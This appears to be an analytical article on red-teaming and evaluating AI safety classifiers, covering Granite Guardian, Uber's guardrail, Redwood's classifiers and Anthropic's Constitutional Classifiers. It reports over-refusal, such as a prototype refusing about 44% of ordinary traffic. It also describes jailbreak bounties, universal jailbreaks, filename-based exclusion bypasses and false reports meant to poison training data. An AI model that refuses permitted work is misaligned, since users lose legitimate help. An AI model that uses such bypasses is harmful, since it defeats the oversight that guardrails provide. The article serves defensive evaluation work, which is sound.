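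Uncertainty sampling selects texts for labelling when the detector is uncertain about them, so it misses confident mistakes. If a detector scores politely worded prejudice at 0.02, uncertainty sampling won't select it, but a red-teamer can still tag it. IBM had already found that its older detectors made confident mistakes on unfamiliar text, so the two methods would complement each other.

The team also had few flagged texts to choose from. The early detector flagged only 409 of 11,000 replies as unsafe, and 400 of the 1,000 selected pairs had to come from that group. The selection must therefore have included nearly every flagged reply, regardless of the detector's confidence.

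Padhi and colleagues describe the human annotation without mentioning the red-teaming interface. IBM clearly kept using human labels, but there is no sign that error tags or edits from the interface were used for Granite Guardian.

### Users complain mostly about wrong blocks

Once a detector is in use, the operator can also learn about its mistakes from users. A user whose harmless request is blocked knows something went wrong and has a reason to complain. Harmful answers that the detector misses may go unreported, because a user who sought one deliberately has a reason to keep quiet, and one who received bad advice may not recognise it as harmful.

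Suppose a detector blocks 1,000 harmless replies in a month and passes 1,000 harmful ones. If 5% of the blocked users complain but only 0.5% of those who received harmful text do, the operator gets 50 complaints about false positives and 5 about false negatives. A developer who treated the complaints as a fair sample would conclude that 91% of the errors were false positives and would probably raise the blocking threshold. IBM's experience with the implicit-hate detector fits this pattern, since users reported false positives and the repairs aimed to reduce them. Red teaming can find the false negatives that users don't report.

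*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's guardrail for customer-facing AI agents. The guardrail blocks attacks, and operators can also have it block requests outside an agent's job, such as a medical question to a ride-booking assistant. Uber looks for messages that it wrongly blocks or wrongly allows. A language model compares each message with written descriptions of what the agent should and shouldn't handle, so developers can repair most mistakes by editing the descriptions, without retraining the model.

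A stronger language model judges messages without seeing the guardrail's decision. Reviewers then examine the cases where the two disagree. They also check a sample where the two agree, to look for mistakes that both models made. Pal and colleagues don't treat disagreement alone as proof of an error. Developers or security analysts also work out why a message was hard to classify. Customers may want something new, the product may have changed, or someone may have invented a new attack.

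A repair then passes through several stages:

1. A program groups the mistakes and drafts new descriptions. It can't change labels or approve its own draft.
2. The team tests the draft on examples that played no part in writing it. The draft has to meet set limits for security, wrong blocks, reliability and speed.
3. A person reviews the draft.
4. The new version judges a sample of real traffic in "shadow mode", while the old version still decides what users see.
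5. The new version takes effect on a limited scale, and the team restores the old one if results get worse.

On the researchers' own benchmark, one round of editing the list of permitted requests cut the share of wrongly approved messages from 9.9% to 4.7%, while wrong blocks stayed at just under 4%. They based the edits on mistakes from the same benchmark, which can exaggerate the gain, although they also ran a held-out check. Adding a list of forbidden requests cut wrong approvals further, to 2.0%, but more than doubled wrong blocks, to 8.2%.

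Pal and colleagues report that in live use the guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate messages and wrongly approves less than 2% of those it should block. The system also rejects very long prompts, which make up 2.1% of traffic, without classifying them. The figure for wrong blocks must exclude these prompts unless more than half of them deserved rejection.

### Exceptions that nobody removes

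When a detector draws many complaints, a developer may simply add an exception that makes it ignore a certain kind of text. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) studied what happens to such exceptions in SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that search computer logs for signs of an attack. For instance, if a rule keeps raising alarms about a harmless backup program, a maintainer can exclude that program.

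Over nine years of revisions, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. The researchers estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. They counted the changes with a program, and a hand check confirmed 83% of the additions it detected, so the exact totals are uncertain. But such errors could not easily explain an imbalance of more than five to one.

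Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that an exclusion removes the reason to review it, because people look at a rule when it raises an alarm and an excluded program no longer raises one. They didn't test this explanation directly, but two results fit it. About half of all withdrawals came within six months, perhaps while someone still remembered the exclusion. Exclusions also lasted about as long when no other rule covered the same kind of attack as when another rule did, although mistakes would be more dangerous without that cover.

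Of the exclusions that named a file or folder, 64% would also cover an attacker's program if the attacker gave it a suitable file name. The attacker would need no special access to the computer.

An exception for harmful text could fail in the same way as one in SigmaHQ's rules, although those rules are not language-model guardrails. An exception for "it is not accurate to say" would have let through many of the rebuttals that IBM's social-bias detector flagged, but anyone could then have got hateful text past the detector by putting the phrase in front of it. A detector retrained carelessly on such rebuttals could learn the same shortcut, and the shortcut would be harder to find than a written exception.

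Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend checking how broad an exclusion is before adding it, and giving it a review date. One maintainer replaced five exclusions based on file names alone with three based on full file paths, which are harder to imitate. A guardrail team could also have annotators review a small random sample of excepted texts each month to see what the exceptions let through.

### False and malicious reports

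A report of a wrong block can itself be wrong. The user may dislike a policy that the classifier applied correctly, or an attacker may report correct blocks in the hope that developers will add the texts to the training data labeled as harmless.

Uber's process limits this risk because no signal from live traffic changes the guardrail automatically. Pal and colleagues also record where each example came from, limit how many can come from one source, and put all variants of the same attack in either the repair set or the test set. An attacker therefore can't easily influence both the repair and the test used to decide whether to accept it.

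Limiting the number of reports from each source helps most when a few accounts file many false reports. Suppose 10 accounts file 400 false reports and 100 other users file one honest report each. A limit of five reports per account reduces the false reports to 50, and their share of all reports falls from 80% to about 33%. But an attacker who spread the 400 reports over 80 accounts would stay within the limit.

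It is safer to use reports to choose which texts to label, but not to set the labels. Labellers can judge a reported text alongside others without knowing that anyone complained, so a false report takes up their time but doesn't change the training data unless they also make a mistake. If reports arrive faster than people can label the texts, the team can sample from groups of similar texts instead of working through the queue in order.

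A team could also give priority to accounts whose earlier reports the labellers upheld. It shouldn't ignore the others, because reports made in good faith can still be rejected often. For example, people who stammer may keep reporting that the detector blocks what they write about their own lives, and a panel of labellers who don't stammer may keep rejecting those reports.

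## Can red-team data show how well a classifier performs?

A red-team database is a poor test of how often a repaired detector still makes mistakes, even though people have already labelled everything in it. Red-teamers keep texts that caused failures, and because of this selection bias, the error rate in the database mostly reflects how people chose the texts.

Redwood Research's story classifiers are an extreme case. The contractors' tool accepted an attack only if the classifier had labeled it safe, so, as Ziegler and colleagues point out, each classifier missed 100% of the texts written against it. The same classifiers missed about 0.1% of the injurious excerpts in ordinary stories. A far better or far worse classifier would also have missed 100% of the attacks, so the 100% figure doesn't measure quality. The time attackers needed and the share of their attempts that failed are more informative,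 but both also depend on the attackers' skill.

### Precision at two prevalences

Suppose a detector catches 90% of harmful texts and flags 5% of harmless ones. Redwood's labellers marked 84% of the adversarial test set as injurious, but only 2.4% of the ordinary test set. The table shows how the detector would perform on 10,000 texts if 84% or 2.4% of them were harmful.

| | 84% harmful | 2.4% harmful |
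|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts | 8,400 | 240 |
| Harmful texts flagged | 7,560 | 216 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 80 | 488 |
| Precision | 99% | 31% |

If p is the prevalence, r the share of harmful texts caught and a the share of harmless texts flagged, then

precision = rp / (rp + a(1 − p))

A team that measured precision on the adversarial mix would expect one flag in a hundred to be wrong, but on the ordinary mix more than two in three would be wrong. If only one text in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 2% of flags would be correct.

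Even non-adversarial data can have a misleading prevalence of harmful examples. About 10% of Redwood's initial training excerpts were injurious because the researchers had picked stories that were likely to contain injuries. They didn't select stories this way for the ordinary test set, where 2.4% of excerpts were injurious.

A team that knows the prevalence of harmful texts in real traffic can use the formula to correct for the difference in prevalence. Adversarial texts are also harder to catch, which lowers r, and that change is not as easy to correct for. If the detector caught only 50% of the harmful texts in the adversarial mix, its precision there would still be 98% (4,200 of 4,280 flags), even though it missed thousands of harmful texts. The false alarm rate a may change too. Many harmless texts in a red-team set are there because an attacker thought they were harmful and the labellers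 disagreed, and such texts are more likely than ordinary harmless ones to set off a detector.

### Mistakes that nobody rechecks

A team can estimate a classifier's error rates in use by labelling a random sample of real traffic. If the team rechecks only the labels on which the classifier and the annotator disagree, it will miss the mistakes they share, as in the earlier example of blind relabelling. This distorts the estimate of recall most, because the harmful texts that both missed are mixed in with thousands that both correctly labelled harmless.

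When reviewers also recheck a random sample of the undisputed texts, the team has to scale up the number of mistakes found there. If reviewers check one text in 20, each mistake counts as 20. The figures below are invented and cover 10,000 texts.

| Detector | Annotator | Texts | Rechecked | Detector wrong | Each stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Harmless | 300 | 300 | 260 | 1 | 260 |
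| Passes | Harmful | 100 | 100 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Flags | Harmful | 200 | 50 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Passes | Harmless | 9,400 | 470 | 3 | 20 | 60 |

Rechecking only the disputed texts gives 300 errors, or 3.0%. Adding the other two rows raises this only slightly, to 368, or 3.7%, but it lowers recall much more. With the disputed texts alone, the detector appears to catch 240 harmful texts and miss 40, a recall of 86%. The full estimate is 232 caught and 100 missed, a recall of 70%.

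The weights matter as much as the extra checks. Reviewers found the detector wrong on 305 of the 920 texts they rechecked, so a developer who forgot the weights would report a misleading error rate of 33%.

The estimate of 60 hidden misses is rough because it rests on three texts. A count of three has a 95% range of about 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to 12 to 175 hidden misses and a recall of 52% to 82%. Checking more texts would narrow the range. The team could also sample more heavily among texts that scored just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common, and give those texts smaller weights. The sample would still need some texts with very low scores, since detectors also give very low scores to some texts they should flag.

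Reviewing only the labels that people dispute raises a similar problem. On Redwood's ordinary test set, a third labeller saw only the excerpts on which the first two disagreed. If the first two had both overlooked an injury in each of five excerpts that the classifier also passed, the classifier's true number of misses would be seven or eight instead of two or three.

### Does training on adversarial data help elsewhere?

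Selection affects training as well as testing. A classifier trained mostly on texts that fooled an earlier one may improve on similar texts and get worse on others. Two large experiments tested this and reached different conclusions, but neither used harmful text.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowd workers to three groups. Everyone wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages and highlighted the answers. One group earned a 15-cent bonus for each question that the model BERT got wrong, another earned it for each question that a similar model, ELECTRA, got wrong, and the third had no model to fool. Across the three groups, 741 people wrote more than 150,000 questions about the same 10,000 passages.

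The researchers then made three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. If three questions about a passage had fooled BERT, those three went into the first set. Three random questions from the workers trying to fool BERT went into the second, whether or not they had succeeded, and three from the group without a model went into the third. Comparing the sets separates the effect of fooling a model from the effect of trying to.

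The table shows how often RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, gave exactly the right answer after training on each set. SQuAD, NewsQA and DROP are existing collections of questions.

| Training questions | Earlier adversarial test | SQuAD | NewsQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that fooled BERT | 21.9% | 60.0% | 33.8% | 34.1% |
| Random attempts to fool BERT | 21.3% | 65.4% | 39.5% | 38.1% |
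| Ordinary questions | 12.8% | 66.4% | 44.0% | 24.4% |

Training on adversarial questions improved performance on the adversarial test and on DROP, another adversarially collected dataset. On other datasets, it usually hurt performance. With BERT instead of RoBERTa, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results on 9 of 12 outside datasets, and by more than 10 points on six of those. Adding the new questions to 23,100 existing ones reduced the disadvantage of adversarial data but didn't remove it on every dataset.

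The random attempts were typically better training data than the successful ones, both on adversarial tests and on outside datasets. A red-teaming project that deletes its failed attacks may therefore be discarding its more useful training data. The successful attempts may have been less useful partly because workers had learned to avoid the kinds of questions BERT answered well. In samples of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT.

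Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, thought one round was too few to judge the method. They ran 20 rounds on a task small enough to make this affordable, deciding whether a statement follows from one of ten passages. One group of workers wrote statements without a model, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round. Other workers then labeled the statements without seeing the writers' labels, and about 7,000 statements per group remained after this check.

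Eight researchers had separately written 1,000 test statements about the same passages without trying to fool any model. For the first four rounds, training on ordinary statements produced the most accurate model. After 20 rounds, the model trained on statements written against the changing target made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the ordinary-statement model. People averaged 93.2%. Adversarial statements cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues consider them better value because the benefit of ordinary statements levelled off early.

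The results are compatible because Kaushik and colleagues collected one round of data and tested on unfamiliar datasets, while Wallace and colleagues collected 20 rounds and tested on passages that also appeared in the training data. When Wallace and colleagues tried two outside test sets, all their models did about equally well, including the one they started with. Long-running adversarial collection may therefore suit a detector with a narrow, stable policy, but there is less reason to expect it to help on unfamiliar traffic.

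Redwood's experiment is closer to guardrail work, and it fits this reading because adversarial training made its classifiers harder to attack but no better on ordinary stories. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic still listed automated red teaming and text that better represents real traffic as two ways to improve their training data.

### Comparing one detector with another

Red-team data understates how well the attacked model performs compared with other models. On the questions that had fooled BERT, the original BERT scored 0%, RoBERTa 7.3% and ELECTRA 7.5%. On ordinary questions, the three scored almost the same, at 73.3%, 73.5% and 74.2%. Ranking the models on the first set would put BERT last because the workers had targeted it. Those questions are still somewhat useful, since RoBERTa and ELECTRA also failed on most of them.

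Suppose red-teamers write 100 texts that detector A misses and 100 that detector B misses. A also misses 40 of the texts written against B, and B misses 70 of those written against A. A team that had collected only the texts written against A would conclude that B was better, since B missed 70 of them and A missed all 100. Testing each detector only on the texts written against the other suggests that A is better, with 40 misses to B's 70. This comparison is fair only if equally skilled people spent similar effort on each detector, which is why Redwood assigned its contractors at random.

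Redwood also ran each classifier on the attacks written against the others. Later classifiers caught more of the attacks aimed at earlier ones. Attacks aimed at the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that retraining left old weaknesses in place and created few new ones.

The same bias favours a new version of a detector over the version that people attacked. Sharma and colleagues, who described Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers in 2025, replayed a sample of old red-team prompts against an improved system, and fewer attacks succeeded. They caution that the result may not be representative because nobody had targeted the improved system.

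### Measuring attacks and wrong refusals together

A classifier that refused everything would withstand every attack, so red-team results mean little without the classifier's refusal rate on ordinary requests.

Sharma and colleagues measured both resistance to attack and refusals of ordinary traffic, but not always on the same system. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total. They could earn up to $15,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all the questions in a field. None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype also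 refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

| System | Evidence on attacks | Ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | About 4,700 hours of human red teaming, no universal jailbreak | About 44% refused |
| Improved method, broad weapons rules | Old red-team prompts, replayed | About 1.7% wrongly refused |
| Improved method, chemical weapons rules | Automated attacks, over 95% blocked | 0.38 points more refusals than without classifiers |

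The thousands of hours of red-teaming and the 0.38-point increase in refusals both appear in the paper's abstract, but they come from different systems. Humans had not red-teamed the system with the low refusal rate. The 0.38 points come from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so they represent about 19 extra refusals.

The attack results are also uncertain. One question was answered successfully in only four reports and another in more than 30, so different questions could have changed the outcome. Sharma and colleagues also concluded that the highest-scoring reports had mostly exploited weaknesses in the automated grading, not in the classifiers. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers had found one universal jailbreak.

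In a 2026 follow-up paper, Cunningham and colleagues report both measurements for each of four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions.

| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
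| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest vulnerability rate, but that rate is based on one successful attempt. The 95% range for a count of one extends up to about 5.6, or 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which is higher than the rate for the oldest design. The researchers also changed the questions and bounties between some tests. The data are consistent with a real improvement but don't establish one. The reduction in computation is clearer, since the final system added less than a twentieth as much as the oldest design.

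The bounty programme also missed weaknesses. None of its participants found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but outside experts found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points from 2025. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of that drop can't come from the new design. The final system even refused slightly more traffic than the second and third systems.

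A flag rate is also different from a false positive rate. Some of the flagged traffic may have been harmful, so at most 0.05% of all traffic was wrongly flagged. Those wrong flags could still fall mostly on a few users. At a rate of 0.05%, a million exchanges would produce 500 flags. If 2,000 of the exchanges were about chemistry and all 500 flags fell on those, the system would block a quarter of them. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in wrong refusals on chemistry questions, so a team should report the rate for the affected field beside the overall rate.

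### What a proof can add

No sample can rule out a rare failure. If a detector catches all of n randomly chosen harmful texts, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmful texts. If 2.4% of texts are harmful, people would have to label about 125,000 to find that many.

*Beyond Red-Teaming*, from May 2026, uses mathematical proof to cover infinitely many cases at once. Many detectors convert a text into a list of numbers x and then calculate the score σ(w · x + b), where w and b are fixed after training. The researchers took the number lists for 10,000 known harmful texts and drew a box around them, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each number. Since σ always rises with its input, the lowest score in the box is at one corner, where

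z = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If σ(z) is above the threshold at the lowest-scoring corner of the box, the detector flags every point in the box. For example, if w = (2, −1), b = 0, the first number is between 1 and 3, and the second is between 0 and 1, the lowest-scoring corner is (1, 1), where z = 1 and the score is 0.73. This proves that the detector flags every point in the box at a threshold of 0.5. If the first number could fall to 0.2, the lowest score would be 0.35 and the proof would fail.

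The researchers trained three detectors for toxic text, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. All three failed the test because every set of boxes contained at least one point that the detector would let through. Such a point may not correspond to any real text, because a box also includes the empty space between examples. But several of the known harmful texts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds, so the detectors also missed real harmful text. Any box that encloses a missed text fails the test, and scoring the 10,000 texts would have been enough to find those misses.

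The Llama detector's results also show that a small test can leave errors undetected. The detector caught all 100 harmful texts in its evaluation sample but missed some in the larger collection.

The researchers' second method replaces the boxes with bell-shaped probability distributions fitted to the harmful texts, and calculates how much of each distribution scores above the threshold. The table compares these certificates with results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, using the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error.

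| Detector | Certified share of the cloud | Harmful texts caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100 | 3 |
| BERT | 55% | 86 | 6 |

The detector that performed worst on real texts got the best certificate. The certified percentages depend on how well the clouds describe harmful text, and the researchers had to use a simpler kind of cloud for Llama. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its certified share to 100%, but BERT then flagged 59 of the 100 harmless texts. A detector that flagged everything would also get a perfect certificate, so this kind of proof, like red teaming, needs to be accompanied by a measured false positive rate.

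Even a successful proof would cover only the final calculation and the region the researchers had drawn. It wouldn't show that a new harmful text falls inside that region. For Llama, a single box contained only 23% of the harmful texts held back for testing. The region also covers only the kinds of harm in the original collection, so a proof about toxic language doesn't apply to weapons or self-harm. When a proof fails, nobody can convert the point where it failed back into a text for a person to read and label.
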